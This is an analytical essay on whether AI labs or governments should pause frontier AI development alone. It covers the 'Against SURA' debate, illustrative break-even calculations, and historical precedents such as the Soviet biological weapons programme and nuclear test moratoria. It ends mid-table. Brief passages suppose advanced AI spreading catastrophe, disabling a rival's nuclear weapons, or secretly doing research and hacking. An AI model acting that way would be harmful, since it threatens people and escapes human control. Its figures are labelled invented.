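In autumn 2026, people who agree that AI might kill everyone began arguing about what a company that believes this should do while its rivals carry on. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument with an essay called "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition. Under this definition, companies that take the danger seriously must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries race on.

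Alexander supports a pause that everyone joins. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral pause while the supporter keeps proposing a mutual one. In "Against SURA", he objects to people who tell anyone who will listen to stop alone.

### Plan A and Plan C

Plan A, in Alexander's terms, is to work for a global pause. Plan C covers everything else, but at its centre is a particular sequence of steps for companies. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

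1. The companies that care about alignment, which means getting AI systems to do reliably what people want, race to widen their lead over the companies that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. (There may be only one such company by then.)
3. They put all their effort into making one system safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

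Alexander thinks a global pause (Plan A) would be best but probably won't happen, so Plan C accounts for a large share of the futures that go well. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking compliance, while Plan C needs companies that care about alignment to be in the lead at the critical moment. If those companies stop now, or their most worried employees resign, the people in charge at that moment will be the ones who worry least. Alexander therefore thinks SURA ruins Plan C for the sake of Plan A, and on balance hurts Plan A too.

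He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four assumptions: alignment is very likely to fail, at least under Plan C; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that the list is incomplete and that stopping could still be right even if all four were false.

### How much a stop would have to achieve

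The dispute is easier to follow with numbers. Leave money aside for the moment and suppose that the company only wants to make catastrophe less likely. It needs an estimate of the chance of a global pause if it continues. It also needs the chance of catastrophe in three situations: a global pause, a race that includes the company, and a race without it. Stopping does good if it makes a global pause more likely. It does harm in the cases where no pause happens, because a careful company is missing from the race. The good and the harm balance when

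rise in the chance of a global pause = chance of no pause if the company continues × (risk without the company − risk with it) ÷ (risk without the company − risk under a pause)

Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening, and catastrophe has a 5% chance under one. In a race, the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the company takes part and 40% if it stops. Stopping would reduce the overall risk only if it raised the chance of a global pause by more than 0.9 × 10 ÷ 35, or about 26 percentage points. Few companies could expect to do that. The table keeps the first two figures and changes the others. All these figures are invented.

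| What the company believes about a race | Risk with the company | Risk without it | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its care would probably prevent a catastrophe | 10% | 40% | 77 points |
| Its care would help somewhat | 30% | 40% | 26 points |
| Its care would barely help | 38% | 40% | 5 points |
| Almost nothing works in a race | 90% | 92% | 2 points |

The last two rows need only a small rise, for different reasons. The bottom row represents the view that alignment is close to hopeless under pressure, which Alexander names as one of SURA's assumptions. The row above it represents a company that thinks a race would more likely than not end well but considers itself hardly safer than its competitors, so it also has little to lose by stopping.

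Mowshowitz is unsure which row is right. He respects people who think alignment is doomed under Plan C but isn't fully convinced, and he thinks alignment might turn out to be difficult but quite achievable. Someone who gives equal weight to the second and fourth rows needs a rise of about 9 points. That is well below 14, the midpoint of 26 and 2, because a pause does the most good if racing is very dangerous.

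### Whether anyone would follow

The rise that a stop would achieve depends mostly on other people. Some evidence comes from September, when the leading companies endorsed a slower pace. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, recounts that the others were answering a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days before, and in Parekh's summary Washington and Beijing "pass". The executives were agreeing to slow down together, and they would give up much less that way than by following a company that had already stopped. Their answers make a joint restriction more plausible but are weak evidence of what a lone stop would achieve.

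Amodei has since gone further and proposed principles for legislation, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They include embedded outside evaluators and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. A company that has stopped might have less say over such laws. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long criticism of the company, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. If a stop lost the company that influence and persuaded nobody, it would make a global pause less likely and would not be justified under any row of the table.

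Stopping could also help even if it persuaded no one. If the company's research brings dangerous systems closer for everybody, stopping leaves more time to negotiate a global pause. This is the third assumption Alexander lists, and it is strongest for a company at the very front of the field.

Mowshowitz holds that people who quit major labs and raise the alarm plainly do have an effect. He also thinks the practical differences between the two camps are smaller than they look, since both want a global pause. He concedes to Alexander that Plan C would suffer if everybody followed SURA to the letter, but replies that each person decides only for themselves, and a little more stopping and warning might help both plans. Suppose five researchers out of a thousand resign from a company and tell a parliamentary committee why. The company's safety work barely changes, its managers learn that staff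 will leave over safety, and the politicians learn of the researchers' concerns. If all the worried researchers resign, however, the company carries on with only those who never worried. Alexander can therefore be right that the whole programme would do harm if everyone followed it, even if a few more resignations would help, as Mowshowitz suggests.

This argument is harder to make for a company. A company can't stop by half a percent, and if it is one of three or four leaders, its departure changes the race a lot. But it can stop for a limited time.

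### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Irving objects that "Against SURA" attacks a strawman, and that Alexander admits this deep into the essay. Irving defends a temporary pause that begins when a frontier company announces it has stopped its capabilities research. The pause could cover only large training runs, or also small experiments aimed at making models more capable. The company defines the pause in terms of its own existing teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits everyone. It offers to adapt and strengthen the definition over time so that other companies and countries can match it.

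Irving would also have the company move its staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. This would reduce leakage, because researchers who still have jobs are less likely to join a rival, and a company that keeps improving its products loses fewer customers. The alignment work might also make the company's next system safer, which an ordinary stop would not.

A temporary pause needs a much smaller rise to justify it than a permanent one does. If a pause that others didn't follow removed a fifth of the 10 points by which the company makes the race safer, the rise needed in the second row would fall from 26 points to about 7.

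Whether one company should stop alone depends on whether it could start again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a general pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding. In this view, investment drives short-run progress, investors are easily scared off, and lost momentum is hard to recover. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this worry baffling. She compares it to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out in case he can never get warm again, and she thinks stopping too little is far worse than stopping too much. Both are writing about AI development as a whole. When one company pauses, its competitors keep the industry's momentum going, and the risk is that investors won't come back to the company that paused. Its board can learn more about that risk from its lenders than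 from either essay.

Irving's other disagreement with Alexander is about what to ask companies for. Irving denies that a promise to pause if others do is strictly easier to get than a pause, even though the promise requires nothing until the others move. A company that makes such a promise has to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and what they will do in response, while a company can stop its own training runs without judging such evidence. For example, if a rival cancels its largest training run but continues hundreds of small experiments, it is unclear whether it has paused. Irving says companies don't tend to act on evidence of that kind.

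The events of September show that executives will readily endorse a mutual slowdown, which counts somewhat against Irving. But his doubt is about whether companies would stop a training run when the evidence is mixed, which is very different from endorsing a slowdown in public. His doubt also applies to Plan C, which requires companies to recognise the last safe moment, agree that it has arrived, and trust each other to stop when they are closest to winning.

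### Whether there will be a lead to use

Plan C uses a company's lead over its competitors to do safety work, so it is worth little without a lead. According to CA23, Anthropic's behaviour shows a similar strategy of racing to the most capable AI it can control, pausing to use up its lead on alignment research, and then finishing the job. CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month.

At the invented rate used earlier, each month of caution near the dangerous moment lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Suppose also that the company makes a race safer only by pausing late, and that the chance of catastrophe in a race would otherwise be 40%. If the company has a one-month lead, stopping now has to raise the chance of a global pause by only 2.6 points to be worthwhile, but with a six-month lead it has to raise that chance by about 15 points.

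Six months is realistic only if the leading American companies pause together. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that the first phase of a slowdown needs no international agreement, just coordination between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reply there illustrates the gap between American and Chinese models with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on October 23. It scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, a score that an American model first passed on April 23. Plan C can therefore use only the lead over the first company that refuses to join. If the three companies have a 40% chance of pausing together late, and otherwise have no usable lead, the expected benefit is 2.4 points and the rise needed is about 6.

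A company's lead over its nearest competitor is thus a poor reason to keep racing. The lead it shares with other companies is a better reason, but a company that relies on it should be able to say what it has done to make a joint pause likely.

Decker sides with Alexander for a reason to do with timing. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years, partly because there are nowhere near enough robots to keep an AI running after a catastrophe. A pause today would therefore waste the safety-minded companies' lead. He recalls that OpenAI declined to release its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, which looks silly in hindsight, and he expects people to feel the same about a pause at today's level of capability. (Mechanize, a company that was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, and Decker says his views are independent of it.)

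If Decker is right about the three years, a board should wait. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on his forecast. A director who gave even a one-in-five chance to dangerous systems arriving sooner would have to go back to the table. Decker also says that nobody will ever know that alignment has been solved, so a call to pause is a call to stop for good. That point would weaken Plan C too, because its late pause would end when rivals caught up, and nobody would know whether the alignment work had succeeded.

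### Who counts as the careful company

Plan C assumes that the leading companies are the safer ones, but Buterin doubts that they can know this. He thinks the plan makes basically the same argument as an American entrepreneur's openly nationalistic tweet, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He has only medium confidence in his own post.

Buterin draws on a distinction in Alexander's older writing between weapons that work equally well for anybody, such as violence, and weapons that work better for people who are in the right, such as logical debate. Plan C is the first kind, since any company convinced of its own virtue can follow the same four steps. Buterin wants people to treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He thinks the AI scene around San Francisco has shifted from building large coalitions to building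 small ones, and that this explains both the crude and the refined arguments for racing.

In the calculation, this is a dispute about which companies are more reckless. A company that thinks the risk is 30% with it and 40% without it should consider that its rivals may think the reverse. If it gives its own view three times the weight of theirs, the figures become 32.5% and 37.5%, and the rise needed falls from 26 points to about 14. If it weights the two views equally, both figures become 35%, and any rise is enough. How far a company should discount its own view depends on whether outsiders agree with it. A company whose safeguards do better in independent tests has better grounds for using the original 30% and 40% than one that can cite only its founders' concern.

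In a reply quoted at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said that Buterin had left out the order of Alexander's preferences. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, which he accepts might fail. He rejects the idea that if bargaining fails, everyone should press the better side to surrender. He reasons the same way about other conflicts. He thinks both American parties are full of bad people but still supports the Democrats as the lesser evil. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would like a world without nuclear weapons but doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He wishes nobody used Twitter but stays on it so that bad people don't dominate the debate there.

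Pace offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a new social media site is so addictive that users are dying, and some people build an equally deadly rival, planning to fix it once everyone has joined. In the last, a company that worked on AI safety is now building a doomsday device, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than the competition.

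The two sets of examples assume different levels of risk from the better side's success. A Ukrainian or Democratic victory isn't itself the disaster that Alexander fears, so it carries little risk and belongs in the top row of the table. In Pace's examples, the better side builds the same deadly thing as its rival, which puts them near the bottom. The nuclear example falls between because a warhead can deter an enemy for decades without being fired, whereas an AI system that its makers can't control may be dangerous as soon as it runs.

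Pace's Mexican example is less damaging to Alexander's argument than it looks. It is told from the viewpoint of a government that can stop both groups and has already stopped the worse one, and Alexander also wants governments to stop everybody. He and Pace disagree about what the citizens should do while the cartels are still arming and the government is not acting. The social media and doomsday cases address that question, and a defender of Plan C would struggle to answer them without evidence that Plan C's company is much safer than the others.

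### When the danger alone is a reason to stop

To some of Alexander's critics, these estimates don't matter much. Like Solzhenitsyn, they think some acts are wrong no matter who else would do them, and that building something that might kill everyone is one of them. This view is deontological, meaning that it holds some acts break a duty even when they would lead to better results. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, but that building such a thing seems evil to him in this sense.

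Ordinary morality gives the duty a good deal of support. The people in danger never agreed to the risk and can't avoid it, and most of them have no vote in the countries where the companies work. The company would also be creating a danger itself, which many people consider worse than failing to prevent someone else from creating one.

Still, the duty can't forbid every risk, because almost anything has some minute chance of leading to disaster. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance to 8,000. Someone who accepts the duty has to say how much danger is too much. That limit applies to the company's own system, not to its rivals' systems. Hardly any version of the duty would allow the work to continue at the 30% risk used above. Mowshowitz's version allows some exceptions, since he says a developer needs "a damn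 good reason" to continue.

Obeying the duty may make catastrophe much more likely. In the second row of the table, a stop that persuades nobody raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 27.5% to 36.5%. Defenders of the duty can say that the rivals would be responsible for the difference. A consequentialist will answer that the deaths would be just as bad whoever was responsible. Better data on leakage or compliance won't settle that disagreement. A board that hides it inside a probability estimate makes it harder to see.

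The duty is also less clear for employees. SURA says alignment researchers should quit along with everyone else, but a duty not to build a lethal system doesn't clearly forbid trying to make one safe. Much depends on whether their work mainly protects people or mainly lets the company move faster.

### A procedure for a board

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, separates three things that safe development depends on: the ability to build new capabilities safely, the ability to measure and forecast the risk, and the ability to hold back when safety requires it. A board could ask for a separate report on each, preferably from people whose pay doesn't depend on the answer, and then work through these steps:

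1. Set a limit on the danger the company will create with its own systems, whatever its rivals do. If the risk report can't show that the next system is below the limit, don't build it.
2. If it is below the limit, estimate the risk of a race with the company and without it. Get outsiders to make the same estimates, and ask what competitors would say.
3. Calculate how much a permanent stop would have to raise the chance of a global pause, and compare that with what the company could plausibly achieve.
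4. If a permanent stop falls short, do the same for a pause of a few months that ends if nobody follows.
5. Compare any reduction in risk with its cost in money, and state whose losses the board is counting.
6. If the company continues, record when it would pause later, which companies it expects to join, and what it is doing to get their agreement.

The fifth step can reverse the answer. If the company whose care would barely help raised the chance of a global pause by 10 percentage points by stopping, twice what is needed, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 1.7 points. That reduction is worth $17 billion to a company that would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, less than the $40 billion that pausing alone cost the company in the first example. It is worth $510 billion to a country that would lose $30 trillion.

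The answer should not stay fixed for long. These observations ought to change it:

| Observation | Estimate it changes | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| A rival cancels a training run after the company pauses | Chance of being followed | Stopping |
| Outside tests find the company no safer than its rivals | Relative recklessness | Stopping |
| The lead over the nearest company outside a joint late pause shrinks to weeks | Value of a lead | Stopping |
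| The leading companies agree on a late pause that each can check | Value of a lead | Continuing until then |
| Safety methods keep working on more capable models, in situations they were not designed for | Odds that alignment succeeds under pressure | Continuing |
| The company can no longer tell from its tests whether a model is safe | Danger of its own system | Stopping |

The board should write down in advance what would count as each of these, because a company earning money from its models will be tempted to find every new result encouraging.

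## Whether others follow when one country stops first

Governments have several times given up a weapon, or stopped testing one, before their rivals agreed to do the same, whereas companies have few such precedents to study. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced America's biological weapons, and within three years the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

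### What the United States gave up

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. He limited research to defence, asked the Defense Department how to dispose of existing stocks, and backed a British draft treaty against biological warfare. He hoped that other nations would "follow suit".

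Nixon treated chemical weapons differently from biological ones. The United States promised never to use chemical weapons first, but under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which put his decisions into effect, it kept an arsenal to deter chemical attacks and retaliate against them. That arsenal held about 30,000 tons of chemical agents.

The decisions followed a six-month review. According to Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird requested the review because he expected criticism of the programmes, already fuelled by the Vietnam War, to grow. The arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker also stressed the effect of television reports on the subject in early 1969.

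In October the National Security Council staff told senior officials that the review had found biological weapons hard to control and their effects hard to predict. They were poorly suited to retaliation, because detecting an attack, striking back and infecting the enemy's population would take time. In an all-out nuclear war they would probably add nothing. The staff therefore found no clear military use for lethal biological weapons, and thought the political damage from keeping a full capability would be "unacceptable". Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, preferred to keep only defensive research.

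Officials also thought they could reverse the decision. The *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* noted that the United States could quickly make biological weapons again if it had a research base and kept its existing factory in readiness. Nixon's *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) promised that intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes, and that an enemy who ignored such restraints would not take the country by surprise.

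The programme was succeeding technically, however, when Nixon ended it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that 25 years of effort had just paid off. The United States had biological weapons that could probably have killed many people, but it already had nuclear weapons that could do the same.

In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons made by living things and so fall between chemical and biological weapons. The stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, but Wampler reports that the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin, an incapacitating one, deserved more research. Over the next three years the military destroyed its biological stocks. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had broken the ban by keeping a small collection, including 100 grams of anthrax.

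### How much the renunciation caused

Britain had already given up its own biological weapons and started the diplomacy before Nixon acted. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, arms-control negotiators had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, but Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. It presented a draft to an 18-nation disarmament conference in Geneva on 26 August 1969, three months before Nixon's announcement. By Leitenberg's account, only Canada had supported it.

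The US renunciation removed a large obstacle to a treaty Britain had already proposed. The National Security Council staff noted that the United States could support the British draft only if it limited its own program to defensive research. Britain's own disarmament had not been enough to bring in the superpowers, and without the US decision the treaty would have lacked one of the two countries that mattered most.

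The Soviet Union opposed a separate biological treaty until 1971. It then negotiated the final text with the United States, and Leitenberg says they dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons.

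Going first may have weakened the American position on inspections. The United States had already renounced the weapons, so it could no longer offer to give them up in exchange for access to Soviet laboratories. It also had little reason to insist on inspections, since it thought a cheater would gain hardly any military advantage. The Soviet Union probably would not have accepted such a trade anyway, given how hard it later worked to avoid inspections.

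Over 100 countries signed the treaty, but most had no biological weapons to give up. The renunciation's direct effect on the danger depended mainly on the Soviet Union.

### The programme behind the treaty

Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to expand to the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was ready to sign. The programme had begun in 1928, but the new version would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or more resistant to medicines. It grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories stood ready in case of war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of getting the order. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, although its stockpile still consisted of older, genetically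 unmodified strains.

Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as part of the civilian biotechnology industry. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Biopreparat reported to a department of the military's General Staff. The government kept the programme more secret than its nuclear weapons, and even in the General Staff, few people knew about it.

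Western governments had signs of the Soviet biological weapons programme long before they had proof. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak at a weapons site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people, according to the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents. The American and Soviet governments argued about the cause throughout the 1980s. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main laboratories, defected to Britain and described the programme. Documents published by the archive show that Soviet officials still decided to keep hiding it.

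Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to shut the programme down. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union had signed the treaty. Talks about giving outsiders access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and Zilinskas says that Russia has since resumed describing the whole programme as defensive.

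### Why the Soviet Union did the opposite

One explanation is that Soviet officials didn't believe the Americans had stopped. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had made them attend briefings where they heard that American research was continuing. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited American biological weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Moscow had decided to expand its own programme by then, so the visit can't have caused that decision. But it illustrates how hard it is to prove that a weapons programme has ended when defensive research continues. Nixon's order made this harder by allowing whatever research into offensive uses was needed to plan defences.

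The United States also gave Moscow reason to doubt that it had stopped. The FBI and the Army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent. Until mid-1971, well after Nixon's announcement, they kept telling Moscow that a secret American weapons programme still existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, says this may have reinforced what Moscow already believed. Leitenberg has since concluded, from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, that it didn't affect the Soviet decision.

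Domestic politics probably mattered more. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the country's leaders, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West's. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov promoted weapons because they were the surest way to get research money. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He found an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme.

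Some officials in the Soviet Defence Ministry opposed biological weapons because they thought them ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with growing nuclear forces. Much the same reasoning had persuaded Washington to end its own programme, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened the Soviet officials' case. One country's example would normally influence another in this way, by giving an argument to people there who already want to stop. In this case they lost, partly because their opponents could claim, wrongly, that the United States had a secret programme.

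There is little sign that the Soviet Union expanded its programme because the United States had stopped. The Soviet military generally copied American technology, and advocates of expansion justified it as a response to American work. In the break-even formula, leakage (λ) was probably close to zero, although the Soviet programme kept growing for other reasons.

### A step that cost almost nothing

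The American decision was sound even though the main rival didn't follow, because the United States gave up little. The loss from the restriction itself (K) was small because most officials considered the weapons useless. The competitive loss (D) was also small because nuclear weapons would still deter a Soviet attack.

In the earlier worked example, the break-even probability for acting alone was 30%. If K and D were a twentieth as large and nothing else changed, it would be 1.5%, and a 10% chance of being followed would lower it to 1%. When K and D are this small, a government needs little information about what its rivals will do to decide whether to restrict AI.

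K may even have been negative. If keeping the weapons would have caused more political trouble than they were worth, the United States had reason to renounce them even if it didn't expect this to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The case is therefore weak evidence that countries will sacrifice something valuable to set an example.

The chemical arsenal is a useful comparison, because the same president considered it in the same review and faced the same rival. The United States kept its chemical weapons because officials thought they might be useful on the battlefield in Europe, where they believed the Soviet Union had the advantage. It agreed to destroy them all only under an international treaty with inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993.

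### Which parts carry over to AI

Advanced AI looks more like the chemical arsenal than the biological one, though it seems more valuable than either. Governments expect it to bring economic growth as well as military power, so few of their agencies would call it useless. If the competitive loss is 20, as used earlier, stopping first makes sense only if the chance that others will follow is above about 18%.

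A country that pauses AI development keeps its chips and most of its engineers, just as the United States kept its factory when it stopped its biological programme, so it can resume quickly. But it can't recover the lost time. Had the United States restarted its biological programme after two years, it would still have had nuclear weapons to rely on, whereas a country two years behind in AI might face a rival whose systems were already designing better ones. Nuclear weapons would probably still protect that country from invasion, unless the rival's AI found a way to disable them.

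A government could hide a forbidden AI project inside a legitimate business, as the Soviet Union hid weapons work inside Biopreparat, because AI that a company trains to write software can also help to design weapons or build more powerful AI. Safety research raises the same suspicion as research on biological defence. A country that stops building more capable systems but keeps studying dangerous ones, as safety researchers would want, will have trouble convincing a rival that it is only studying them.

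Having to hide would hurt a country that cheats on an AI agreement less than it hurt the Soviet Union. A hidden weapon can't deter anyone, and Zilinskas notes that Moscow gave up deterrence when it signed the treaty. A hidden AI system could still do research, break into computers and improve its successors.

The United States gave up little when it renounced biological weapons, so the decision revealed little about how much it would sacrifice for safety. A leading country that paused its AI development, however, would be giving up something its rival knew to be valuable. The rival would have better reason to believe that the country was really afraid, and might then take the danger more seriously itself. But the rival would also have more to gain by continuing its own development.

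### Three later attempts

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted to keep testing new weapons, doubted that anyone could verify a ban, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but the United States carried out about two dozen tests while it was in force, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

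The moratorium did lead the Soviet Union to let American scientists set up earthquake sensors near its main test site in 1986, which helped to show that outsiders could monitor a ban. The United States carried out its last test in 1992, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996. But by 1992 the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union had dissolved, and either event explains these steps better than a pause that had failed years before.

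Moving first worked much better in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to respond in kind, and Gorbachev did so eight days later. According to a CIA document reposted by The Black Vault, Gorbachev promised to take 503 long-range missiles off alert. He also promised to cut Soviet long-range warheads to 5,000, instead of the 6,000 allowed by START, a treaty the two countries had signed that July.

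Neither side gave up much that it still wanted. Many of the American weapons were meant to stop an invasion through Germany, which had reunified the year before, and both governments worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the Soviet Union broke apart. According to the CIA document, some of the 503 missiles were already out of service. No inspections checked the promises about short-range weapons, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all of them.

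In April 2022 the United States pledged not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. Such tests scatter debris, as a Russian one had five months earlier, and the debris can damage other satellites. The pledge required little change, because the United States had not destroyed a satellite this way since 2008. Canada joined within weeks. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution urging all countries to make the same pledge. More than 30 countries had joined by the end of 2023, but Russia, China and India, the only other countries that had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, had not. Russia and China had voted against the resolution, and India had abstained.

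| First step | Cost to the country that took it | What its main rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| US renounces biological weapons, 1969 | Very small | The Soviet Union signed a treaty after 28 months and secretly expanded its programme |
| Soviet Union stops nuclear tests, 1985 | Moderate: nearly 19 months without tests | The United States kept testing |
| US withdraws short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Small | The Soviet Union announced similar steps after eight days |
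| US gives up destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Very small | Russia, China and India had not joined by the end of 2023 |

The anti-satellite pledge is the clearest example of norm leadership, in which a country tries to change what others consider acceptable by changing its own behaviour first. This can work even if rivals don't change their behaviour immediately. The ban on biological weapons didn't stop the Soviet programme, but it gave the Soviet Union a reason to hide it and gave Western governments grounds to demand its closure. These effects took decades to matter, so a country that expects dangerous AI within a few years can't count on them.

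### Counting only the followers who count

To estimate the chance that others will follow, a government should first define following as stopping the dangerous activity, not just signing a treaty or making a pledge. It should also exclude countries that were never going to do the activity. If 30 countries without frontier developers endorsed an AI pause, the direct benefit would be close to zero because their share of the risk would be close to zero.

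By this standard, the main rival followed in one case out of four, which suggests a starting estimate of about 25%. Four hand-picked cases can't support a more precise one. The figure may be too high for AI, because in the one success both sides were giving up weapons they no longer much wanted.

The next adjustment is for rivals that would have acted anyway. Gorbachev's quick response in 1991 matched Bush's proposals closely, so the American announcement almost certainly influenced it. Yet the Soviet Union was short of money, feared losing control of its weapons and had just signed START, so it might have made some of the cuts regardless. If there was an even chance of that, the American example counts as half a success in four attempts, or 12.5%.

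The table shows the worked example under three views of that 25% chance. As before, the adopter gets credit only for its own share of the risk when the rival would have stopped anyway.

| Chance the rival stops if the adopter doesn't | Chance it stops if the adopter does | p* if D is 2 | p* if D is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 12.5% | 80% |
| 12.5% | 25% | 15.4% | 98% |
| 25% | 25% | 20% | 128% |

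Confusing these cases noticeably changes the threshold when the competitive loss is modest. If the loss is large, someone who confuses them and is nearly certain of catastrophe may conclude that a restriction is justified when no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

A government could get better estimates by asking forecasters separately how likely each rival is to stop by a certain date if the government's own country stops now, and how likely if it doesn't. The forecasters should include people who know the rival's internal politics. A rival is more likely to follow if a faction that already wants to stop, like the sceptics in the Soviet Defence Ministry, has influence over the decision. Forecasters should also consider how the rival would verify that the first country had stopped, and who in the rival's government would benefit from denying it.

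A rival may be less likely to pause if one country stops first. It might have accepted a joint pause in exchange for something, but see no need to once the other side has stopped without asking for anything in return. The United States took this risk when it gave up its biological weapons before settling the treaty's terms. If forecasters put the chance that the rival pauses at 15% with a unilateral pause and 12% without one, the government should credit its example with three percentage points, even if many smaller countries welcome the pause.

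## Estimating how often agreements are kept

In the four cases where one country stopped first, its main rival followed only once. A rival that signs an agreement is more likely to stop, but q also depends on whether it then keeps the agreement. News from the negotiations is the best guide to whether it will sign. To judge whether it will comply, a government can look at a century of agreements in which countries gave up weapons or profitable products.

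### Choosing cases and defining a breach

Countries have made more than 250,000 international treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) cites a count of 10,189 agreements that the United States alone made between 1789 and 1979. Most treaties cover subjects like air travel or postage, where cheating gains a country little, so their overall compliance record is a poor guide to whether countries would keep an AI agreement. The useful cases are agreements in which members gave up something valuable and a cheater could gain at the others' expense.

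A breach also counts in the break-even calculation only if it brings back much of the danger or gives the cheater a real advantage. A country that files a late report has technically broken its promise, but it hasn't made anyone less safe. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to the speed limit on American highways, where the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour too fast and the police rarely object.

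Secret cheating is the way of failing that is most harmful to the adopter, because the adopter keeps restricting its own AI until it discovers the cheating. A country that withdraws openly usually gives some months' notice, and if an agreement expires, both sides knew the date when they signed.

Counting acts that a treaty allowed, or arguably allowed, as violations makes the record look worse than it is. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) lists the Japanese battleship Yamato, which was 95% heavier than Japan had announced, as a violation of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships. But Japan started building the Yamato in 1937, after leaving the treaty. The paper also lists two American aircraft carriers that were about 3,000 tons over the limit. The United States justified the excess with a clause that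 allowed 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack.

### The record of some well-known agreements

| Agreement | Parties | In force | Main known breaches | Time before others found out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
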